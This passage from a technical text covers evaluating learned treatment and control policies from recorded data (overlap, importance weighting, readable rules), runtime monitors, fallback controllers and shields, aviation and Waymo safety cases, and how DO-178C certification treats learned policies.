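Engineers can simulate a cart-pole millions of times, but no simulator reliably predicts how a patient will respond to a drug. Researchers therefore have to judge a new treatment policy from records of past decisions, usually made by doctors, before anyone tries it on patients. The records show how each patient fared on the treatment they received, but not how they would have fared on another.

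### Overlap

Researchers can still compare treatments if similar patients received different ones. Statisticians call this condition overlap, or positivity. If μ(a | s) is the probability that doctors gave treatment a to patients in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy would give it, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, state the condition as

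```
μ(a | s) > 0   whenever   π(a | s) > 0
```

In words, doctors must at least sometimes have given such patients the treatment that the policy recommends. An invented table for two drugs shows what happens otherwise:

| Patients | Recovered on drug A | Recovered on drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 450 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Severe illness, healthy kidneys | 60 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Severe illness, failing kidneys | 40 of 100 | 0 of 0 |

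Suppose a policy gives everyone drug B. No patient with failing kidneys received drug B, so the recorded recovery rate in the last row is 0 divided by 0, and the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. The overall rate would then be between 84% and 92%, compared with 82% if everyone received drug A. Drug B therefore looks better on average even if it cures none of the patients with failing kidneys. Ten times as many records from the same doctors would still contain no such patient on drug B.

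We might fill the gap by assuming that Drug B would help this group as much as it helps the other severely ill patients, where it adds 10 percentage points, and so would raise recovery from 40% to 50%. This is plausible if it was only by chance that nobody in the group received the drug, but dangerous if doctors avoided it because failing kidneys can't clear it from the body. Chatton, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?*, call the first case a random violation and the second a structural one. Extrapolation may get around a random violation, but no statistical procedure can fix a structural one, and telling them apart requires knowledge of the subject.

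Even with overlap, the comparison can mislead. If doctors tend to give drug B to the fitter patients within each row, and the records don't include fitness, drug B will look better than it is.

### Importance-weighted evaluation

To estimate how a new policy would perform, researchers can give more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen:

```
weight of a patient = product over all decisions of  π(a | s) / μ(a | s)
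estimated score     = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights
```

This weighting is the same correction that testers use when they oversample dangerous cases, except that here the doctors have already chosen the sample. If the policy always recommends a single treatment, a patient's weight drops to zero as soon as the doctor does something else. If doctors choose the recommended treatment half the time, only about 1 in 1,024 patients will have received it at all of the first ten decisions, so 10,000 patient records contain about ten patients with nonzero weight.

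The effective sample size measures this loss:

```
effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)
```

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 10,000/9,412, or about 1.06, because one patient determines almost the whole result.

The collapse is common in practice. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) evaluated policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 500 patients. The clinicians' policy had an effective sample size of 500, but no other policy exceeded 2.1, even though the researchers capped the ratio for any single decision at 20. For one neural policy, one patient carried 499.9 of the total weight of 500.

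An estimate based on very few patients can be absurd. In the sepsis data used by Matsson and colleagues, 86% of patients survived, but importance weighting put survival under randomly chosen treatments at about 99%, with an effective sample size of 1.6.

Researchers can calculate the effective sample size before looking at any outcomes. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies* (2026) uses it to check for overlap, and *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests it as an advance warning of unreliable evaluations.

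Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, trains a model to predict the future score after each treatment. It doesn't discard patients, but the model has to extrapolate where doctors never gave a treatment, and the result may not show this. It can also go wrong in other ways. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used it on 44,894 Korean stroke patients, for whom importance weighting left an effective sample of about 94. The learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points, with a p-value of 0.0002.

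Most of this gain came from how the score was defined. The score depended on disability after three months, which partly reflects how ill a patient was on arrival. Rhee predicted each outcome from the patient's condition on arrival and scored only the difference from this prediction. With this correction, the gain fell by 75% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Rhee estimates that the correction also removes about a quarter of any real treatment effect, which is too little to explain the fall.

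### Readable policies that stay close to practice

One remedy is to design the policy so that it can be evaluated from the records. Matsson and colleagues fit decision trees to predict which treatment doctors choose. Each leaf groups patients whom doctors treat similarly, and the new policy gives everyone in a leaf the most common treatment in that leaf.

For rheumatoid arthritis, this policy had an effective sample size of 406, compared with 3 to 7 for four policies from reinforcement learning. For sepsis, it had 64, compared with 2 to 19 for the reinforcement learning policies. The arthritis policy also did better than the doctors' actual choices, by an estimated 1.8 points on a disease-activity scale where 10 marks the border between low and moderate. Unrecorded differences between patients could account for some of that improvement.

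Other policies chose, from the three most common treatments in each leaf, the one with the best average outcome. The effective sample size fell to 17 for arthritis and 7 for sepsis. These policies use the same trees and are just as easy to read, so the better overlap of the earlier policies comes from staying close to common practice. A neural network that imitated the majority of doctors should have the same advantage.

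Staying close to practice also limits what the policy can improve. It can make treatment more consistent, but it can't identify a rarely used treatment that would be better.

### OverRule

A leaf's average can hide a gap inside the leaf. OverRule (Oberst, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) learns short rules that describe where the gaps are. An older approach finds the single largest box of patients for whom both treatments were reasonably likely, but one box can't describe an L-shaped region or show the limits of the study population.

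OverRule works in four steps:

1. It scatters made-up patients evenly over the possible values of all variables. It then looks for a short rule that covers nearly all the real patients, say 98%, and as few made-up ones as possible. A rule that covers few made-up patients encloses a small volume, so it fits tightly around the data.
2. For each real patient inside this region, a separate model estimates the probability of each treatment. The program marks the patient as having overlap if every probability is above a chosen minimum.
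3. It learns another short rule that separates the marked patients from the rest.
4. A new patient counts as supported only if both rules hold.

For the two drugs, the result might look like this, with age in years and severity on a scale from 0 to 10:

```
records exist:      age ≤ 85  and  severity ≤ 9
both drugs tried:   age ≤ 60  or   severity ≤ 6
```

A doctor can see from the last line that the records contain no fair comparison for patients over 60 with severe illness. In step 2, the program can instead mark only whether doctors sometimes gave the treatment that a particular policy recommends. This is enough to evaluate that policy, because evaluating a fixed policy requires data only along the runs it would produce (*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

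Oberst and colleagues tried the method on several real problems, including opioid prescriptions after surgery. The readable rules identified overlap about as accurately as black-box methods. The results still depend on the chosen minimum and on the model that estimates the probabilities. Also, when there are many variables, evenly scattered made-up patients rarely land near the real ones, which makes it hard to distinguish a tight rule from a loose one.

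### Comparing a policy with the rules, leaf by leaf

Suppose a hospital considers this policy for adults:

```
if severity ≤ 4:      drug A
else if age ≤ 70:     drug B
else:                 drug A
```

Doctors gave drug A to every kind of patient in the records, but they never gave drug B to patients over 60 with a severity above 6. Each leaf is a box, and so is each gap, so a reviewer can find where they intersect by comparing thresholds:

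| Leaf | Recommendation | Patients without support |
|---|---|---|
| Severity up to 4 | Drug A | Over 85 |
| Severity above 4, age up to 70 | Drug B | Severity above 9, or over 60 with severity above 6 |
| Severity above 4, over 70 | Drug A | Over 85, or severity above 9 |

The most serious gap is in the middle leaf. Counting records would miss it, because the leaf may contain hundreds of patients who received drug B but none who were both older and more ill. The hospital could add a test for these older, sicker patients and leave the decision to a doctor.

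Unsupported recommendations are easier to list in advance for a readable policy than for a neural network. The same rules can flag individual patients under a network as they arrive, but listing all of the network's unsupported recommendations in advance requires a solver or converting the network into a tree. Checking recommendations against these rules does not show which ones are harmful, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps reviewers catch bad ones.

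### Recent uses of readable rules for gaps

Chatton and colleagues extended an algorithm called PoRT, which grows small trees on one variable at a time, then on pairs, and so on. It flags any group of at least 1% of the sample in which the treatment or condition of interest is rarer than a threshold. They applied it to a survey of students, in an analysis of how childhood violence would affect later dating violence if everyone were highly religious.

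Among the 1,175 students who had experienced childhood violence, the threshold was 2.1%, and the algorithm flagged 13 groups. One was a group of 57 students whose parents had particular levels of education, and 2% of these students were highly religious. The researchers judged this gap to be random, since the parents' education doesn't prevent a student from being religious. Most of the flagged groups had fewer than 30 members, so chance likely explains many of them.

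In *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026) use trees to find people for whom a randomised trial provides little evidence. They applied results from a job-training trial to all eligible adults in the United States. They estimated that training would raise the chance of finding work within two years by 2.7 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −10.5 to +15.9.

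The method distinguishes between groups that were rare when the trial began and groups that shrank because people dropped out. It ignores a rare group if outcomes in it hardly vary, because a few people are then enough for a precise estimate. Removing the poorly supported groups made the interval 60% narrower.

The narrower interval applies to fewer people. Overlap weighting also changes which patients the estimate describes, because it gives the most weight to those who could plausibly have received either treatment. *What is Overlap Weighting, How Has it Evolved* (2026) recommends it when overlap is partial. In the two-drug example, patients with failing kidneys would get a weight of zero. The estimate would be more reliable for everyone else, but a safety reviewer would still have to decide what to do with the patients it leaves out.

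*MOSIC (2025)* instead requires overlap when searching for patients who benefit from a treatment. One version uses decision trees with up to five levels, so the groups it finds are fairly easy to describe.

### Monitors for unfamiliar states

A machine can enter a gap in the recorded data at any moment, so it needs a monitor that detects this during operation. The simplest monitor checks whether each variable is within its recorded range. It misses unusual combinations, such as an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, if both numbers occur separately in the data.

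Other monitors measure the distance from the current state to the nearest recorded state, or estimate how dense the records are around the current state. An isolation forest splits the data at random until each point is alone, and treats points that need few splits as unusual. *Harnessing the power of virtual (digital) twins* uses this method to check overlap for individual patients. Rules like OverRule's can also serve as a monitor, and they let an operator see which condition failed.

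All of these methods need a threshold for flagging a state as unfamiliar. If a cart-pole controller makes 50 decisions per second and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of familiar states, the monitor raises a false alarm every two seconds on average. A less sensitive monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar states.

A monitor can also miss changes that don't appear in its inputs. On a wet road, a car's speed and distance from an obstacle may be familiar even though its brakes work only half as well. Comparing predictions with measurements can reveal this. If half a second of full braking should reduce the speed by 2.5 metres per second but reduces it by only 1.25, the equations no longer fit. However, the monitor can detect this mismatch only after the car has started to brake.

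States that appear often in the recorded data aren't necessarily safe. Cart-pole training produces many records of falling poles, so a monitor based on those records may accept a state from which the pole can't recover.

### Switching to a fallback controller

When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback controller can take over. This is a simple controller that engineers trust to keep the system safe, though usually not to do the job well. The switch must happen early enough for the fallback to keep the system safe.

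Take the car from the section on generalisation, which needs 0.1v² metres to stop from speed v. The fallback is full braking. The main policy chooses an acceleration u every half second, up to 2 metres per second squared. With d for the distance to a fixed obstacle, the complete switching rule is:

```
d_next = d − 0.5v − 0.125u
v_next = v + 0.5u

if the monitor accepts (d, v)  and  d_next ≥ 0.1 × v_next²:
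    apply u for half a second
else:
    brake fully
```

The condition lets the main policy act only if the car could still stop in time afterwards. Full braking preserves this ability, because each metre the car travels while braking reduces both its distance to the obstacle and its remaining stopping distance by a metre. So a car that can stop in time when it starts never hits the obstacle, provided the equations are right.

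The proof doesn't depend on how the main policy works, so the policy could be a three-leaf decision tree or a network with a billion parameters. For this specification, only the switching rule and the fallback need to be simple enough to verify, which removes a major reason to make the main policy readable. Engineers often call this arrangement a Simplex architecture.

Checking the present state instead of the next one would be too late. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 45 metres from the obstacle, needs only 40 metres to stop, so the rule would allow it to accelerate. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, half a second later it is moving at 21 metres per second with 34.75 metres left. It now needs 44.1 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second even under full braking.

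The fallback's safety proof must also hold in the conditions that trigger the fallback. If the wet road halves the braking force, a car that switches to the fallback at 21 metres per second with 44.1 metres left hits the obstacle at about 15 metres per second. Engineers can plan for the weaker braking by requiring 0.2v² metres to stop, but then the car must keep twice the distance on dry roads too.

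Some systems cannot be stopped. A hospital can return a patient's treatment to a doctor, but the illness continues, and the doctor may have no more evidence about that kind of patient than the policy was based on.

### Shields and barrier functions

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and changes or blocks it if it is unsafe. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, 52 metres from the obstacle, and the policy proposes an acceleration of 2. The switching rule above would brake fully. A shield could interfere less by reducing the acceleration to 0.93, the highest value that still lets the car stop before the obstacle.

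The steel-rolling simulator's list of permitted reductions was a simple shield, but it didn't keep the best program from getting stuck. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields for reinforcement learning mainly on small problems with discrete states.

A barrier function can make the intervention more gradual. For the car, B = 0.1v² − d is negative as long as there is distance to spare. A controller could require

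```
B(next state) ≤ 0.5 × B(present state)
```

so that the car uses up at most half of its spare distance in each period. In the example it has 12 metres to spare and must keep at least 6. It therefore has to brake at about 1.9 metres per second squared, even though it could still accelerate slightly without losing the ability to stop. The factor of 0.5 is a design choice, and a stricter value makes the car slow down earlier.

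### Density limits for a whole run

Shields and barrier functions usually enforce physical safety. Engineers can also restrict a system to states and actions for which they have enough data. Checking each action separately isn't sufficient, because an action with enough data can lead to a state where no available action has enough.

Suppose a robot in state P can go left, which appears 500 times in the records, or right, which appears 80 times. Going left leads to a state where the best-recorded action appears only 3 times. Going right leads to a state where the robot can stay indefinitely by repeating an action with 90 records. A controller that compares only the record counts of its immediate actions goes left and then has almost no data to rely on.

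To avoid this, the controller can give each action a value G that accounts for the rest of the run. If N(s, a) is the number of records of action a in state s, and s′ is the next state, then

```
G(s, a) = min( N(s, a),  max over a′ of G(s′, a′) )
```

An action's value is the smallest number of records the robot will have to rely on at any step if it takes that action and then always chooses the best-supported one. Going left has a value of 3 and going right has a value of 80, so a minimum of 50 rules out going left. In 2022, Kang, Gradu and colleagues developed a version for continuous states, called a Lyapunov density model, which uses data density instead of counts.

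The calculation requires a model of where each action leads. If engineers learn this model from the same records, its predictions are least reliable near the edge of the data, where the limit matters most. The limit also doesn't ensure that the well-recorded states are safe, since the robot might have 90 records of staying in a ditch. Engineers therefore have to combine the limit with a safety condition, and the two can conflict.

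A disturbance such as a gust can also push a drone into a state where every action has fewer than 50 records, so no action satisfies the limit. The drone then needs a fallback controller with a safety proof that covers that state.

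## What aircraft and vehicles in service have shown

Aircraft have used simple safety rules of this kind for decades. Some filter out faulty sensor readings, some push the nose down before a stall, and others generate instructions for pilots to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had written these rules out in full, but investigators have still traced serious accidents to states that the rules handled badly.

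### ACAS X and its table

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system, to replace the one that large passenger aircraft already carry. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X gives the pilot one of 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute". Otherwise it reports "clear of conflict".

Nobody wrote these decisions by hand. The designers estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, and a program calculated a score for each advisory at every point on a grid of possible encounters. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between the nearest grid points and picks the advisory with the best score. An engineer can look up any point, but the grid is far too large to read through:

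```
187 closing speeds × 37 angles × 101 distances
× 25 × 25 vertical speeds × 45 height differences
× 33 states of the previous advisory  =  648,591,384,375 points
```

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked this table together with its developers. They first worked out a safe region for each advisory. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The lowest path that obeys it accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it reaches that rate, then continues in a straight line. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so the intruder is safe if, at every future time t,

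```
|r − ct| > 500    or    h < H(t) − 100
```

Here r is the horizontal distance, c is the closing speed and h is the intruder's present height above the aircraft. H(t) is the height of the lowest path, measured relative to the moving intruder. Any other path that obeys the advisory is higher, so it is safe too.

The researchers then produced a computer-checked proof that no near collision can occur as long as every advisory respects its safe region. They also rewrote the condition as an equivalent formula that doesn't refer to every future time, so checking a grid point took only simple arithmetic.

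With a pilot who reacts after three seconds, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3% of the grid, were counterexamples, meaning that the table's advisory failed the safety condition although another advisory would have met it. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory meets the condition, so they aren't all safe.

The percentage may also be too low. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), a longer paper on the same version of the table, reports almost the same number of counterexamples, but from a check of only the 196 billion points where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". On that basis, the share is nearly 8%. Neither figure is a share of flights, since some grid points describe encounters that hardly ever happen.

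One of the counterexamples involves an aircraft climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, and is descending just as fast. The two are closing at 180 feet per second, so they pass after about 22 seconds. The table's advisory is "do not climb", and a pilot who obeys it at once levels off in the intruder's path:

| Height above the starting point after 22 seconds | No advisory | "Do not climb" |
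|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,111 feet | 155 feet |
| Intruder | 89 feet | 89 feet |
| Separation | 1,022 feet | 66 feet |

Jeannin and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor estimates of when the two aircraft would meet, which the developers then set out to improve. Independently of the proof, the developers had used simulation to find a similar case, described in the 2016 paper.

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious than they look, because ACAS X can change its advice every second. For the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore also counted the points where no later advisory was certain to prevent a near collision, although a different first advisory would have left a safe way out. They found between 32 million and 899 million such points, depending on how quickly and strongly the pilot reacts. At one of them, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300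 feet higher and descending faster. ACAS X tells the pilot to keep descending, and by the time a stronger advisory takes effect, even the steepest descent available is too slow. An early instruction to climb would have avoided the near collision.

The researchers call this comparison a thorough test, "not a verification", because aircraft usually fly between grid points. An invented example with three scores shows what can happen there:

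| Advisory | Left grid point | Halfway | Right grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| No advisory | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Halfway between the two grid points, the system gives no advisory, which isn't the best choice at either point. Checking both grid points would miss this. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight, and it left out the corrections ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground.

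### Later work on ACAS X

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the intruder flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently, and proves conditions under which the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. The proof needs a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no pilot can be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) simplifies the original proof by transferring its result from the safety condition that includes "at every future time" to the one that omits it.

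For ACAS Xu, a version for drones that advises turns instead of climbs, engineers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that take up about a thousandth of the space. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near collisions and found that some ordinary encounters could lead to one, even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the networks' advice and an intruder flying straight.

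Networks can also pass such checks. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves two networks safe for simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) builds on the safe regions to check a network that gives vertical advisories. It proves the network safe in two cases, each in under half an hour, but finds that in another case the network gives an unsafe advisory to descend just after the pilot has been told to climb. The safe regions can therefore be used to check both tables and networks, and an engineer can read the formula for a safe region even if the policy being checked is unreadable.

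### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The dive threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the dive to an explicit rule for filtering one measurement.

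The measurement was the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight computers push the nose down first. Three units supplied this angle, and the computers filtered their readings roughly as follows, where "differs" means by more than a fixed amount:

```
every 0.04 seconds:
    if any unit has differed from the middle reading for over 1 second:
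        ignore it for the rest of the flight

    if unit 1 or unit 2 differs from the middle reading:
        hold the last good value for 1.2 seconds
        then accept the average of units 1 and 2 once, unchecked
    else:
        use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast it changes
```

The computers could have used the middle reading alone, which no single faulty unit can push far off. But the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct reading from the left. The designers therefore averaged one sensor from each side and added protections against faults:

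| Fault in unit 1 or unit 2 | What the computers do |
|---|---|
| Jumps to a very wrong value and stays there | Hold the last good value, then stop using the unit |
| Drifts further and further off | Allow a brief, minor effect, then stop using the unit |
| One short spike | Hold the last good value until the spike is over |
| More spikes within the 1.2 seconds | Ignore them |
| A second spike under way just as the 1.2 seconds end | Accept it as a real reading |

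The last row shows what happened on flight 72. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees. According to Airbus's simulations, unit 1 briefly gave a reading of 50.6 degrees, and gave it again as the holding period ended. The computers accepted the average, about 26 degrees. After the spike, this value fell only gradually because of the limit on how fast it could change. Two protections against a high angle of attack moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by ten degrees in total. The pilots' inputs had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds.

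Backup computers did not help, because they used the same filtering rule. After the first dive, a fault check handed control to other computers. Less than three minutes later, further spikes caused a second, milder dive.

### Why reviews and tests missed the fault

Airbus had reviewed the design, assessed its safety, tested it and run simulations. The ATSB notes that none of these exposed the flaw, and that the process didn't fully consider frequent spikes from one unit. Nobody had seen a unit fail this way before, and the unit manufacturer's safety analysis hadn't predicted it. Airbus had considered whether two units might fail together with similar wrong readings, but judged this extremely improbable.

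Ordinary flying was unlikely to reveal the problem either, since only one case is known in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

The software did exactly what Airbus had specified, so a proof that the code matched the specification would have succeeded. Airbus had written the requirements in a graphical language with strictly defined symbols so that programmers would be less likely to misread them. A more useful specification would have required that no single faulty unit could move the accepted angle far from the true one. A solver checking that requirement could probably have found the failure, but only by examining at least 1.2 seconds of readings, or 30 samples. It would have missed the failure with a limit of ten steps, like the one in the first proofs for cart-pole.

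The explicit rule made the accident easier to explain. Airbus identified the dangerous timing and reproduced the dives in simulation. It then redesigned the rule so that, according to the ATSB, incorrect data from any one unit no longer affects it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The control law in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), automatically pushed the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. Unlike the Airbus computers, it had the simpler weakness of relying on a single sensor at a time, so it had no second reading to compare.

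According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 12 minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated a stall and MCAS had responded by pushing the nose down.

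In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. MCAS reset when the pilots trimmed the nose back up, and if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This rule suits an aircraft that really is close to a stall, but with a stuck sensor it could keep undoing the pilots' corrections.

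Anyone who knew that MCAS used one sensor could have asked what would happen if that sensor gave a false high reading, because this failure doesn't depend on an unusual pattern of spikes. But reviewers can only ask this if they know how the rule works. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators. The panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess it properly, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).

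The safety assessment was also fragmented. Reuters reports the panel's finding that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents submitted to the FAA. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel also considered the control law too aggressive. But the panel did not require its members to agree, so some conclusions may reflect a minority view, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*.

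The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to MCAS in simulators without simulating the sensor fault that would set it off. Boeing made the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moves, push the nose down, but the pilots didn't face the false warnings that the same fault would cause. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the NTSB called for better flight testing of such systems.

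### Waymo's record and its freeway suspension

Unlike a readable policy, the rule by which Waymo's driverless taxis drive is one nobody can read in full. Their overall safety record is strong. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, by the company's own count, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their driverless miles.

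An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found 68% fewer crashes per mile than with human drivers in four cities. That figure counts all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so it measures something different from the previous percentage.

On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless taxis from its freeways over two incidents, which Kelety (2026) describes in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. On 5 November, three of the taxis drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get past police vehicles that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo says the recent construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

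These incidents hardly affect the safety record, because a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles to it but no crashes. Freeway rides were also fairly new. They began in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 after similar incidents and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts 13 earlier incidents in closed freeway construction zones.

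When Waymo's freeway service began, one of the company's engineering directors said that construction and police activity can be different on freeways, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. A year later, the cars failed in both situations.

CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the state regulator, the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action, so the earlier fix had not solved the problem. The earlier recall notice, quoted in an article on Freedom Bunker, attributes the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These are different faults, and the quoted wording does not specify which occurred, although Waymo's engineers may know more.

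### The limits of case evidence

The accidents prove that explicit rules can fail in states their designers didn't foresee, since a single failure is enough to show it.

Accident reports can't show how often such rules fail, because investigators don't write reports about the many flights on which a filter correctly discards a bad reading. The ATSB report on Flight 72 is unusual because it gives the number of flight hours. Even so, a single event in 28 million hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. It is also weak evidence about other rules, which have different gaps and are exposed to different faults.

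The cases also don't show whether an opaque policy would have done better. No neural network was flying an A330 with the same faulty unit. Nobody had seen this fault before, so a network trained on recorded flights would have had no example of it and might have smoothed out the spikes or reacted even more violently. The 737 MAX crashes are even harder to attribute to the form of the rule, since a neural network relying on the same single sensor could also have been misled.

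Waymo's record doesn't settle the question either, because it compares the cars with human drivers, not with cars that follow readable rules. A fair comparison would need both kinds of policy to do the same job and a record of how often each met the dangerous condition. Even comparing two robotaxi companies is currently difficult. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) notes that Waymo is the only major operator to publish its driverless mileage voluntarily, and researchers can't calculate a crash rate without mileage.

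The two repairs may also have turned out differently because one task was harder, even if readability had no effect. Airbus found and removed a precise fault in a filter that handled three readings of one angle. Waymo's driverless cars have to interpret a whole road, and they entered construction zones again after a fix.

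## What certification rules require

The filter that failed on Qantas flight 72 had passed certification. Software certification mainly means showing that a program meets its written requirements, and the filter did. Learned policies fit this system badly, because nobody writes requirements for the individual thresholds of a tree or the weights of a network. Regulators are still deciding what evidence to accept instead, and most of their rules for machine learning are drafts.

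### Requirements and coverage in aircraft software

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American body RTCA issued in late 2011. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At the higher levels, engineers write requirements for the software as a whole, refine them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and trace every piece of code to a low-level requirement. They then write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests execute. Level C requires the tests to reach every statement, and level B requires them to reach every outcome of every decision. Level A requires MC/DC, which three test runs satisfied for the cart-pole tree.

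For that tree, the requirements might look like this:

```
H1   Keep the pole within 12 degrees of vertical.

L1   If the angle is at most −0.014, push left.                (line 1)
L2   Otherwise, if the angular speed is at most −0.201,
     push left.                                                (line 2)
L3   Otherwise, push right.                                    (line 3)
```

Each line of code traces to one low-level requirement, which would be impossible for a single weight in a neural network. Tracing those requirements to higher-level ones is harder. H1 explains why the controller pushes left when the pole leans left, but not why the threshold is −0.014 instead of −0.02. A fitting algorithm picked that number to match a network's recorded actions. In DO-178C, a requirement that goes beyond the higher-level ones is called "derived". Engineers may use derived requirements, but they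 have to justify each one and pass it to whoever assesses the safety of the whole system. The designer of a hand-written controller can usually give a reason for a threshold, such as sensor noise. Knowing only that an algorithm chose the threshold gives a safety assessor little basis for judging it.

Writing L1 to L3 after training is also somewhat circular, because any tree passes tests that engineers derive from its own printout. The faulty example tree from the section on proofs would pass if it had a low-level requirement to apply +1 whenever x exceeds 0.599. The pole that leans 0.1 radians and rotates at 2 radians per second falls even though the code meets L3 exactly. A test of H1 from that state would reveal the failure, but DO-178C lets the engineers choose the starting states.

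Coverage also depends on how a programmer stores the tree. The same policy can be a table of thresholds with a short loop that reads it:

```
n = root
while n is not a leaf:
    if state[variable[n]] ≤ threshold[n]:   n = left[n]
    else:                                   n = right[n]
return action[n]
```

A single test with an upright pole rotating left at 0.5 radians per second takes the right branch at the first node and the left branch at the second. This executes every statement and both outcomes of every decision, so it achieves full coverage even at level A. For the drone tree with 177 nodes, one well-chosen test would do the same. A neural network has the same loophole, since its code is also a short loop over stored numbers. DO-178C separately requires engineers to verify that such stored values are correct. They can measure the size of a fuel tank, but no independent source gives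 the correct value of a learned threshold.

Coverage analysis does catch some mistakes. In the tree whose first threshold was mistakenly written in degrees, no test at a permitted angle reaches the first branch, so engineers would have to explain what that branch is for.

### When a proof can replace tests

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers mathematical proof. Moy, Ledinot and colleagues explain in *Testing or Formal Verification* that DO-178C allows formal verification to replace certain forms of testing. Airbus had already done this on the A380. Military Embedded Systems reports that in 2002 the company used a tool called Caveat to prove low-level requirements instead of running unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately.

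The supplement matters only to developers who want to drop some tests. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, describes the standard as "at least as good as" a conventional approach. Engineers must also state every assumption and justify that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a proof of something false. The audit tool for the steel-rolling programs would not have qualified as sound, because it "proved" a requirement that the best program violates.

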